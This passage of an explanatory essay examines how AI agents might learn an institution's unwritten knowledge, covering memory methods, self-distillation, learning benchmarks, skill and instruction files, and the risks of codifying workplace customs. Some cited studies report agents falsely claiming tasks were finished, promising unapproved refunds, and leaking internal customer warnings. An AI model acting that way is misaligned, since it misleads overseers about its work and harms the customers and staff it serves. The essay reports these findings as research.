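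People also deliberately keep sensitive matters off the record. A manager who suspects a supplier of fraud may tell a colleague in person because a court could later demand the emails. An agent that reads everything gives people another reason to avoid writing things down. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, staff worried that an agent would take what it had learned in a chat among 20 people and share it with 1,500. They doubted that fixed rules could prevent this, since people also find it hard to judge what is safe to disclose. Teams may therefore exclude agents from the conversations where the agents would learn the most.

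Deletion rules remove other evidence. If the hospital deletes chats after 90 days, an agent that arrives in June will find no chats from November's budget round and only about three months of messages about the purchasing committee.

The files that remain may be out of date or contradict one another. *Reimagining Enterprise RAG for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes business software in which the word "offer" refers to eligibility rules in the ordering system, validity rules in the catalog and discount rules in billing. The rules change with each release, so a description that took specialists months to write would be out of date by the time they finished it, and new documentation written for agents would need constant updating.

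Records can also show a decision without its reason. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested whether models could learn private exceptions to a public rule from past decisions. A leading model decided 347 of 360 new borderline cases correctly. But in two runs on the same records, it gave identical answers to the test cases while producing two different rules, which gave different results on 450 other possible cases. Two smaller models each left out the same part of a rule. Their versions fitted every past decision, so nobody could have caught the mistake by checking the records.

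The hospital's log has the same problem. The committee may care whether the head of the workshop is happy, or it may only want an estimate of the maintenance cost. Both rules fit all 50 requests, but they would lead to different decisions about a scanner whose supplier includes maintenance in the price.

It is also possible that asking the workshop makes no difference, and that people who take the trouble to ask also write better requests. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) points out that logs don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. Another year of similar records wouldn't settle the matter, but the committee's chair could probably explain it quickly.

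## Can current AI systems learn an institution on the job?

Current agents can learn from experience, mostly by saving text and rereading it later. If the committee postponed an agent's request for a scanner, the agent could write "ask the head of the workshop first" in a file and read it the next month. It is less clear whether an agent can develop an experienced colleague's judgment this way, or whether that requires changing the model's weights.

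There are five main ways to carry something over from one task to the next.

| Route | What it keeps | Where | How the model uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Everything the agent has read and written | The context window | It can consult the whole record at every step | The record outgrows the memory, or the model loses track of it |
| Notes | What the agent thought worth writing down | Files outside the model | It reads them when a session starts | A note is wrong, out of date or missing |
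| Retrieval | Original documents and messages | A searchable database | A search copies passages into the context window | The search misses the right passage, or the agent doesn't search |
| Fine-tuning | Habits and facts from many examples | The weights, or a small addition to them | It needs no reminder | There are too few examples, or new training damages old skills |
| Self-distillation | The effect that a session's context had on the model's behavior | The weights | It needs no reminder | It also preserves the session's mistakes |

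### Six months in the context window

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers whether a company could use a shortcut and put six months of work into the context window, since people often say that employees take six months to become productive.

The main cost is memory. For every token it reads, a model computes lists of numbers that it uses when it processes later tokens, and it keeps them in what engineers call the KV cache. Patel uses Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, as a reference. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 "keys" and 8 "values" for every token. Each of these is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes up 2 bytes, so one token needs

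80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 kilobytes

An agent that reads and writes 40,000 tokens a day, about 30,000 words, would process 5 million tokens in 125 working days. At 320 kilobytes per token, the cache would take up about 1.6 terabytes, more than eleven times the 140 gigabytes of the model's own weights. A second agent with a different job would need its own cache.

Much of an institution's local knowledge is smaller than that. A year of the purchasing committee's meetings, at about 100,000 words, would come to roughly 133,000 tokens and take up roughly 43 gigabytes of memory. The meetings would fit in current context windows. Several of these hold one to two million tokens, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

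Newer designs need less memory or computation. Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts memory use in half, to 0.8 terabytes. Patel mentions two other methods, sparse attention and cache compaction. With sparse attention, the model consults only some of the earlier tokens at each step. This saves computation, but it saves memory only if the model also discards the rest. Cache compaction replaces many entries with a few. If a design kept one entry for every 50 tokens, six months of work would take 32 gigabytes, but the agent might lose an important remark.

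Google's Titans design goes further. According to Transformer, a small memory module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. In Google's Nested Learning, some layers change quickly and others slowly. The Nested Learning test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

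A record may not be much use even if it fits in the context window. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that a model may perform worse if its developers train it on short contexts and people then use it with long ones.

### Notes and search

Notes are much cheaper, but somebody has to choose what goes in them. *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the company's model Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it is clear what will happen next.

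*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) describes how several Claude models kept notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noted every battle, object and character. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files, many of them out of date, and it spent much of its effort searching them. It won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans and rules that it had checked, and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are also better at most other things, so their tidier notes may explain only part of the difference.

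A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. In one run, Claude recorded the wrong location for a building, relied on the note and kept walking in circles. Anthropic's remedy, called "dreaming", is to have the model review its notes between sessions. The model rereads the original logs, corrects mistakes, links related notes into a kind of wiki and picks out a few to load at the start of the next session. In this case it found the error and got past the obstacle, with no change to its weights at any point.

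Newer models also take better notes. In a test where models answered questions about a database and could learn from their mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded unchecked guesses, while Claude Opus 5 recorded rules it had verified, earlier answers and warnings about pitfalls. Instructing a model to record only its failures made its memory less useful than letting it choose what to record.

Retrieval avoids choosing in advance, because the original documents stay in a database until a search brings some into the context window. It is also the only practical way to use a large archive. Anthropic tested memory on 350,000 internal company documents, about 420 million tokens, which would need 134 terabytes at Llama's rate. On 25 questions about company documents, Claude Opus 5 met 53 percent of the grading criteria with search alone and 61 percent when it also had a wiki, according to *에이전트 메모리,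 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The wiki gave no clear advantage on a task where one document usually contained the answer, probably because a wiki mostly helps by connecting documents that a search would return separately.

These methods matter more as agents run for longer. Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. Such an agent could follow a scanner request from the first email to the final order, whereas one that starts afresh for each task would see only part of it.

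### Training on a company's own work

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples from a particular field or employer. That material then doesn't have to be included in each prompt, but the new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing earlier training data in with the new examples.

They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, one part of a model might be a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, or about 67 million. LoRA adds a correction made by multiplying two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together these hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the original table, so a company could keep a separate correction for each department. Transformer compares LoRA to adding sticky notes to a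 cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

The harder problem is that changing weights usually takes many examples. Patel notes that products that keep learning after release teach the model the same thing across huge numbers of users. The coding tool Cursor, for example, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which edits people accept. The purchasing committee makes only a few dozen decisions a year, so it would provide far fewer examples.

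Some start-ups now sell regular retraining to individual companies. Trajectory updates its customers' models once a week and leaves them unchanged in between, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, a June 2026 news story. In the talk *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, Denton (2026) explains how a second firm, Applied Compute, trains on records of its customers' agents at work. The talk's main demonstration shortened a model's reasoning on public coding problems without lowering its test results. That could save a customer money, but it doesn't show that the model learned how any customer works.

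Companies have reasons to be careful with such updates. Users could teach a model bad habits, deliberately or not. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid if the model keeps changing.

### A model as its own teacher

By the end of a long session, a model may handle a company's work well because of what is in its context, such as a full week of work on equipment requests. On-policy self-distillation is meant to move that improvement into the model's weights.

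1. A copy of the model without that context, called the student, writes an answer to a request.
2. A copy with the context, called the teacher, goes through the student's answer token by token. It doesn't write an answer of its own. At each point, it works out how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
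4. After many such answers, the company can delete the context, and the student handles requests without it.

"On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts rather than by copying someone else's. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out that the teacher does better because it has more information, not because it is a larger model. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can sometimes judge a continuation better than it could produce one unaided. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) also allows for a larger model as the teacher, in which case the student benefits from that model's ability as well.

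A common measure of the gap between student and teacher is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose the student has written "Before I submit the form, I will". It gives a probability of 5 percent to "ask" as the next word, while the teacher, which has seen requests fail, gives it 80 percent. If we treat all other words as one alternative, then D = 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.80) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.34. If training raises the student's figure to 50 percent, D falls to 0.22, and it reaches zero when the two agree. The student gets a correction like this at every word, whereas a committee's decision gives it one verdict on the whole request.

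In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught a small model three skills in turn: answering chemistry questions, using software tools, and medical reasoning. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but when it was trained on the same examples with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once it began the next.

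On the tool-use task, the model solved 42 percent of problems by itself and 100 percent when it acted as a teacher and was given a demonstration. The demonstration was a worked answer to the same problem, which makes the perfect score less impressive. But Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the teacher wasn't just copying.

They also taught the model facts from about 200,000 tokens of articles on natural disasters in 2025. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, for which they turned the articles into questions and answers about five times as long. The original articles would fit in a large context window, so for a small body of facts it may be easier to let the model read them.

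The method has weaknesses. If the student makes a mistake early in an answer, the rest of the answer follows from it, and the teacher's corrections become less useful. Patel says that having the teacher rewrite the answer from that point seems to fix this. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) warns that a larger disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily make for a better lesson. For instance, a teacher that has seen last week's order number will disagree strongly with a student that hasn't, but the student doesn't need to memorize that number.

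The teacher also can't correct errors in the session it learned from. If the agent worked all week on the wrong assumption that the committee only wanted a cost estimate, self-distillation would train that assumption into the weights. An employee could delete it from a file of notes, but not from the weights.

### Practicing in a simulation

Patel also uses "dreaming", but for a more speculative idea than Anthropic's. The model would build a simulation of its workplace, practice in it and update its weights from the results. This could turn a little real experience into a lot of practice. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing program that would probably beat a human novice after two hours each on an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, it plays out dozens of simulated ones.

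A workplace is much harder to simulate than a video game. To practice persuading the head of the workshop, an agent would need a simulation that reacts as she does, but how she reacts is largely what the agent is trying to learn. If the simulation were wrong, more practice would only make the agent better at dealing with the simulation.

### Tests of learning from experience

The least encouraging results come from *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents as if they were interns in a simulated workplace called Trainee-Bench. In one experiment, agents did a set of tasks on "Day 1", were told which steps they had missed, and wrote down lessons. On "Day 2" they did the same types of tasks with different details. GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33.

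Both models improved slightly on hard tasks, by 0.04 and 0.03, but did much worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues found that agents often failed at a different step on the second day, so the lesson from the first didn't help. On easy tasks, they had made few mistakes to learn from, and the few lessons they wrote could mislead them. No agents did the second day's tasks without notes, so part of the drop may be because those tasks were harder.

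On a set of hard tasks, hints from people raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.24 to 0.83, while repeated rounds of learning from its own attempts added only 0.04. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because hints can include some of the reasoning an agent would otherwise have to do itself. Still, GPT-4o could often do the work once someone told it what to look for, much as the physiotherapist could once she knew whom to ask. Both models in the learning test are old.

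Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *Learn2Play Bench* and found that the models do learn. The researchers wrote 20 text games whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times with its weights unchanged.

The table shows results for two models with different kinds of memory. "Peak" is the average best score, and "gain" is how much the score rose between the early and late attempts.

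| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3: peak | Gain | Claude Opus 5: peak | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | +0.3 | 53.4 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | 63.3 | +16.9 | 60.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons from each attempt | 61.6 | +14.8 | 64.8 | +11.6 |
| A prompt that it keeps revising | 62.4 | +1.8 | 66.1 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful attempts only | 56.1 | +4.8 | 50.7 | +0.7 |

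Agents without memory didn't improve, so the gains in the other rows come mostly from memory. Li and colleagues stress that complete records can work better than summaries, because an agent can go back to the evidence when a conclusion turns out to be wrong. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, an agent told itself to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. But complete records did better than summaries only with Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 reached higher peak performance with two kinds of summary than with complete records.

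The software around the model mattered just as much. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Opus 5 reached a peak of 81.8 and gained 27.1 points. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the best student scores averaged 84.3 across games. Li and colleagues conclude that top human players still do better, but the 84.3 average uses a different top student for each game. The top five students averaged 75.1, well below the agent. Students tried more varied strategies than agents. After a setback, the top three students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents.

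In half of the games, the characters or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. These changes slowed learning for most models but affected Claude Opus 5 only slightly. In an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some weaker agents chose the third item on a menu because the third item had worked before, even though the menu had changed.

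Real institutions are harder to learn from than these games, which give a score after every attempt, always respond to the same action in the same way, and can be restarted. An agent can't send the committee the same scanner request ten times to learn how it responds.

What an agent learns in one job may not help in another. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) introduced AFTER, a set of 382 workplace tasks across six roles in technology companies. Agents use 22 "skills", written instructions for things like handling PDF files or querying databases, and revise them with experience. Revising the PDF skill on project managers' tasks raised scores on those tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it on data scientists' tasks raised theirs by 6.2. When agents used one role's version for the other role's work, scores fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points. The two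 versions conflicted because project managers needed summaries for executives, while data scientists needed data they could analyze.

More varied experience sometimes helped. Hermes, one system for revising skills, lost 1.4 points on new tasks after narrow experience but gained 18.0 after varied experience. Two of the other four systems did slightly worse after varied experience. After narrow experience, another system, EvoSkill, gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had practiced but lost 2.7 on new ones. A company that checked only the practiced tasks would have thought the agent was learning well.

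This kind of specialization isn't always a fault when an agent is learning about a particular institution. A note about the head of the workshop at one hospital isn't meant to be useful at others. Specialization becomes a problem when the agent can't tell which of its lessons apply only to that institution.

### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practice. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce a podcast. The models were moderately good at tasks such as picking clips. They improved with correction during a session, but lost the improvement when the session ended.

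Patel argued that notes wouldn't solve this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, who has never played either. Summaries of a session also leave things out. A coding agent would undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary didn't say why they had made it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and expected fewer than a quarter of such jobs to disappear without further progress.

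One reply is that the gap between models and people is a matter of degree. People learn at work largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and further training can adjust a model in much the same way. On this view, models judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for judging it favorably, and they learn less from each example. Both abilities can improve gradually without a new kind of system. Epoch's tests of its own work also suggest that many failures have nothing to do with learning on the job.

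The results since 2025 mostly support this reply. Newer models with only text memory improve over five or ten attempts at an unfamiliar game, and they write better notes than older models did. The saxophone is an unusually hard case because playing it depends on bodily skill, while much office work consists of reading and writing. Patel's example of the lost reason is more of a problem for office work, but an agent that keeps the original record can look up the reason.

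In a later essay, Patel accepts that models learn well within a session but argues that what they learn still has to reach the weights, because people get better at a job by forming intuitions rather than by keeping every observation within reach. Some researchers expect this to take major changes. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and absorb new information without losing the old. Others, such as Nathan Lambert, think scaling up present methods will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The memory system Anthropic described that November still does not change the weights.

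Another reply is that specialized fine-tuning may be enough. A developer could train a general model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for one firm and then for one department. Retrieval and a long context would supply the remaining details. This is more plausible for a large firm with thousands of documents and a training budget than for a podcaster with a few editors. Fine-tuning also helps least with the most local knowledge. A hospital group could pay to train a model on years of equipment purchases, but someone would still have to write a note about what one committee's chair cares about and correct it when the chair retired.

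## What changes when organizations redesign their processes for AI agents?

An institution can write down how it works instead of waiting for agents to learn it. If the hospital added the question "Has the head of the workshop agreed?" to its purchasing form, neither the physiotherapist nor an agent would have to discover the custom. An organization is legible to the degree that it records how it works in a form that an outsider or a machine can read and act on. Lima's municipality became more legible to applicants when it published its inspectors' checklist.

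Redesigning processes for AI agents moves the effort from the newcomer to the insiders, who have to agree on what the custom is, write it down and keep it up to date.

### Instruction files, skills and tools

Software teams have gone furthest in redesigning their processes for AI agents. Many code repositories now include an instruction file for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. The file might explain how to run the project's tests or which code style the maintainers expect. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public repositories have one.

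A skill file covers one kind of task instead of a whole project. It is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, and the agent usually sees only the skill's name and a short description until it opens the folder. Tool connections let the agent act as well as read. Gruenbaum and colleagues explain that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface that lets a model call a company's tools, for example to look up an order without clicking through a website.

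Organizations can also write down who may approve what and record the reasons for decisions. The reasons matter because several rules can fit the same decisions, as they did in the hospital's log.

### A refund exception, written down

Suppose an online shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days. A senior support worker also refunds customers who missed the deadline because they were in hospital or a relative had died. If the order was expensive, she messages someone in finance first. New colleagues learn this by asking her.

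A manager could write the custom down by going through last year's late refunds with her and asking why she approved or refused each one. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) proposes a seven-part format for the result. For the late refund, it might look like this.

| Part | What the shop might write |
|---|---|
| Intent | Refund customers who missed the deadline because of serious hardship |
| Procedure | Confirm who the customer is, find the order, check the date and the reason, then decide |
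| Tools | The order database and the refund system |
| Metadata | The rule's owner and the date of its last review |
| Governance | The agent may refund up to $200; a named finance manager decides on anything larger |
| Continuations | Reply to the customer and record the reason |
| Validators | A script that checks the amount and blocks a second exception within a year |

Agents can already follow rules about when to escalate a case. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent authorized to refund up to $500 was asked to refund $899. It opened a ticket for a billing administrator and logged what it had done. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a refund agent's instructions consist of eight rules, one of which is to escalate the case when a customer isn't eligible.

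The shop gains speed and consistency, and it keeps the rule when the senior worker leaves. If it receives 100 late requests a month and each takes her ten minutes on average, she spends 1,000 minutes on them. If the agent settles 80 and leaves her the hardest 20, at 20 minutes each, she spends 400. The agent handles 80 percent of the requests but saves her only 60 percent of the time because it takes the easy ones. Her successor may also find the hard cases harder without having practiced on easy ones.

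Some of her judgment is lost. She could often tell when a customer was making up an illness, and she would have recognized a house fire as serious hardship even if it wasn't on a list. Other judgments move to whoever writes the agent's instructions. *DRIP-R* (2026) tested agents on refund requests where the written policy was ambiguous. Agents told to be direct refused the most requests, and those told to be very helpful refused the fewest. A manager who chooses an agent's tone may therefore be setting refund policy without realizing it.

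A written rule also has to describe a process that exists. In a task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), large refunds require approval from Finance, but there is no way to get it. An agent fails the task if it promises the refund or claims to have passed the request on. A support worker would probably discover the problem the first time she tried to get approval.

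### Do instruction files help?

In controlled tests, instruction files did not clearly help coding agents complete tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects, with and without the developers' own instruction files. These files improved success by 2.4 percent on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Files that the models wrote themselves lowered success by 2 percent, which was also within chance, and raised costs by 23 percent. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, model-written files again made no clear difference to success and raised costs by 20 percent.

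The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, the agents used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for much of the extra cost. But the project overviews common in these files didn't help them find the right code any faster.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable gain from context files in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its runs without a context file and 56 percent with one, while Codex passed 59 percent without and 57 percent with. In the nearly successful attempts that Khatri examined, the agents had mostly made programming mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

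One local fact did seem to save time. A project's file included a warning that its full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24 percent sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, but Khatri cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files also made agents faster.

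Both experiments counted a task as a success if the code passed tests. Those tests couldn't show whether the code followed the project's conventions, which is a large part of what the files are for. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed such tests. An experiment in which maintainers judged code written with and without these files would be more informative.

### Do skill files help?

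The results for skills vary much more. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent overall, and from 40.5 to 53.0 percent on office tasks. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for programming and found that the average score rose only from 76.6 to 76.9 percent.

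The way researchers chose the tasks explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills had no measurable effect, so their average covers only tasks where skills matter. Han and colleagues started from publicly downloadable skills, many of which cover programming knowledge that models already have.

Han and colleagues classified four of the 98 skills as helpful and two as harmful. Their test would flag up to about five even if no skill had any effect, so most of those six labels deserve little weight. The two largest effects are more convincing because they appeared with every model and agent program. One skill, which led agents to use a standard library they often overlooked, raised scores by 17.7 points, and another lowered them by 17.0.

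A skill that is almost right for a task can make an agent perform worse. In one task, the agent had to put four files in a folder called "ci". Its skill contained a template for exactly that kind of file, but with a different location, and the agent copied the location too. It failed 14 of 16 checks, though it had passed all 16 without the skill. Similarly, a shop that copied another company's refund procedure could send its exceptions to an approver it doesn't have.

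Agents also need to find the right skill. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks and made the right skill gradually harder to find. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 35.4% |
| The right ones, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The right ones, but the agent decides which to load | 51.2% |
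| The right ones mixed with similar ones | 43.5% |
| The agent searches 34,000 skills that include the right ones | 40.1% |
| The agent searches 34,000 skills without the right ones | 38.4% |

Most of the 20-point gain disappears once the agent has to search a large collection of skills, even when the right ones are in it. Two weaker models did slightly worse in the last condition than with no skills at all. A large company that asked every team to write skills could create the same problem.

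Short skills work better than thorough ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points and comprehensive ones by 0.7. Skills that agents wrote for themselves before starting a task lowered pass rates by 8 to 12 points. Drafting skills from records of earlier work is safer but adds little. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports changes between −0.5 and +3.8 points on customer and employee support tasks.

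Companies' own skills may be more useful than public ones, because a model can't have learned a firm's private rules in training. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) tested 58 skills in production use and found a benefit in 72.8 percent of 947 paired trials, though its score measures more than whether the agent got the right result. All these experiments used models older than the current best. A stronger model needs less general programming advice, but it still needs to be given the firm's own rules, such as who approves a $300 refund.

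### Yahoo's skills

Bakal, who works at Yahoo, argues that the main obstacle for coding agents is how companies organize their knowledge, not the models' ability. Yahoo put this idea into practice with 87 skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 Yahoo engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week.

This is a useful first-hand account but weak evidence for the theory. Engineers' estimates of time saved can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 trial showed. The survey also can't show whether a better model without the skills would have saved as much. Khatri found that agents failed mostly through programming mistakes, which counts against the theory, although those agents worked on public projects, which require less inside knowledge than work at Yahoo.

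Written knowledge also needs maintenance. Bakal cites research on 2,303 instruction files that found people keep revising them, much as they revise a program's settings. Someone has to notice when any of Yahoo's 87 skills goes out of date.

### Scott's warning

James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is largely about what goes wrong when governments make society legible. States introduced permanent family names, censuses and standard units of measurement so that officials could tax and govern people they had never met. Scott accepts that much of this was useful, but he sees danger when planners mistake the simplified description for the whole society and rebuild society to match it.

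One of Scott's main examples is forestry in Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species so that they could calculate the timber in a forest from a table. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones grew worse, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. They eventually put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace what they had removed.

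Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes push aside. Some of it is easy to put into words. In one story, Squanto tells New England settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves are the size of a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed date in an almanac, that rule adjusts to a late spring.

The refund rule could fail in the same way as the forests. It might work well for a year because the senior worker is still there, quietly correcting the agent's worst decisions. If the shop concludes from this success that it no longer needs her, it will lose the corrections that the success depended on. If a postal strike then delays thousands of returns, the rule will have no category for that kind of delay.

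One reply is that a company can change a rule in an afternoon, while a forest takes decades to regrow. A company can also keep people to handle exceptions and have the agent refer unusual cases to them. Scott partly anticipates this, noting that big companies simplify as eagerly as states do but their simplifications have to be profitable. The worst disasters in *Seeing Like a State* also needed a government that could impose its plan on people who couldn't resist. A shop's customers can go elsewhere if a new process serves them badly, but people claiming a state pension don't have that option.

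The reply works only if somebody notices that a rule no longer fits. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested how outdated stored experience affects agents. In one set of tasks, the meaning of a number in a system had changed, such as when the urgent end of a priority scale switched. Agents succeeded 63 percent of the time with no experience, 100 percent with current experience and 23 percent with outdated experience. In 92 percent of the failures with outdated experience, the agent reported that it had finished the task, so a company that relied on its agents to report problems would have missed nearly all of these failures.

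Exceptions can also become bad rules. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways this could happen to a customer-service agent. It might remember full refunds for lost packages and give them to customers who had signed for the delivery. Or it might read that people who return a lot of goods are cheats and start refusing their requests automatically. A person who reviewed a random sample of decisions, including ones the agent classified as routine, could catch both mistakes, but the review would take some of the time the company hoped to save.

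Quick revision isn't necessarily improvement, either, as Social Security's repeated changes to its rules on phone claims showed.

### Why employees might keep knowledge to themselves

The senior support worker is hard to replace partly because only she knows how exceptions work. Once she has explained them for the skill file, the shop needs her less. She may also have little say in whether her knowledge is captured. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) describes how a support worker's knowledge could pass into a company's AI without anyone interviewing her. The worker edits an assistant's reply so that it grants a hardship exception, and the software logs the edit. A quality team turns the edited reply into a model answer, which the assistant looks up in later cases. The company then uses the original and edited replies to train the next assistant.

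She could ask the company to delete a model answer with her name on it, but by the last step there is nothing separate to delete. If she leaves, she keeps her skill but loses access to the assistant she taught. If her job depends on the assistant, she can't withhold her corrections without giving up the tool.

In their draft paper *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) report a large online experiment in which full-time American workers shared less of their expertise once they understood that an AI could learn from it. The workers' preferred solution was to own their data individually. Cullen, Li and Li argue that this would stop the withholding but could leave workers worse off as a group. If ten people know the refund custom and one sells a record of it, the shop has less reason to pay the other nine for theirs.

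In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals work through a realistic problem, such as a discount negotiation, and then asked whether an organization could reuse what they had written. Thirty of 31 agreed when the users would be other professionals, compared with 23 of 30 when the users would be AI systems. Those asked about AI worried more about losing control and influence. None of the participants was risking their own job, so a real employer might meet more resistance.

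Withholding can be hard to detect. Someone could describe the refund procedure accurately but leave out the check that catches most false claims, much as one of the laser scientists did with visitors. But *Hivemind* (2026) argues that most knowledge stays unshared because employees are busy or don't know who would benefit. Setting aside time for writing would help with that, but it wouldn't address employees' fear of being replaced.

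Employers could also reward people for sharing their knowledge. Cullen's *Creating AI Coworkers* describes a trial at a large consulting firm, running from July 2026 to July 2027, in which employees train AI coworkers on what they know. Half of the employees get credit for this through recognition and promotion opportunities.

### Who else can read the process

If a company's agent can read a process, so can anyone else with the same access, including a contractor, a departing employee or an intruder with a stolen password. An impostor like Postel could learn from a folder of skill files what he would otherwise have to ask colleagues about.

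Agents can also accidentally reveal rules. In an example from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent noted that it should not mention internal warnings on a customer's profile, then included details of them in its reply to the customer. Someone who learned the shop's late-refund rule would know to claim a hospital stay once a year, on an order under $200.

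The shop can limit the damage by giving each agent only the files its job requires and by checking claims against evidence, such as a hospital letter. But redesign also makes a stolen login more useful to a thief. Before, finance approved a large refund because the senior worker asked, and they might have noticed if a stranger using her account didn't sound like her. Once the refund system pays anyone with the right permission, a thief with her login gets her authority as well as the information.

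## Can mass deployment supply the missing experience?

An agent that works for one purchasing committee sees twelve meetings a year. If copies of the same model worked for 2,000 hospitals, together they would see 24,000. Some people therefore expect wide deployment to supply the experience that agents lack. The AI company would collect records of what the copies did and how it turned out, train the shared model on those records, and send the improved version to every customer.

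Patel argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI companies now waste most of this experience. They use roughly 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to run models for customers, and that work does little to improve the models. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent will work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or thumbs down. The company would then train the lessons of the successful weeks into the model's weights, perhaps by self-distillation. Existing versions are much narrower.

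### How Cursor learns from its users

The clearest working example is Cursor's Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

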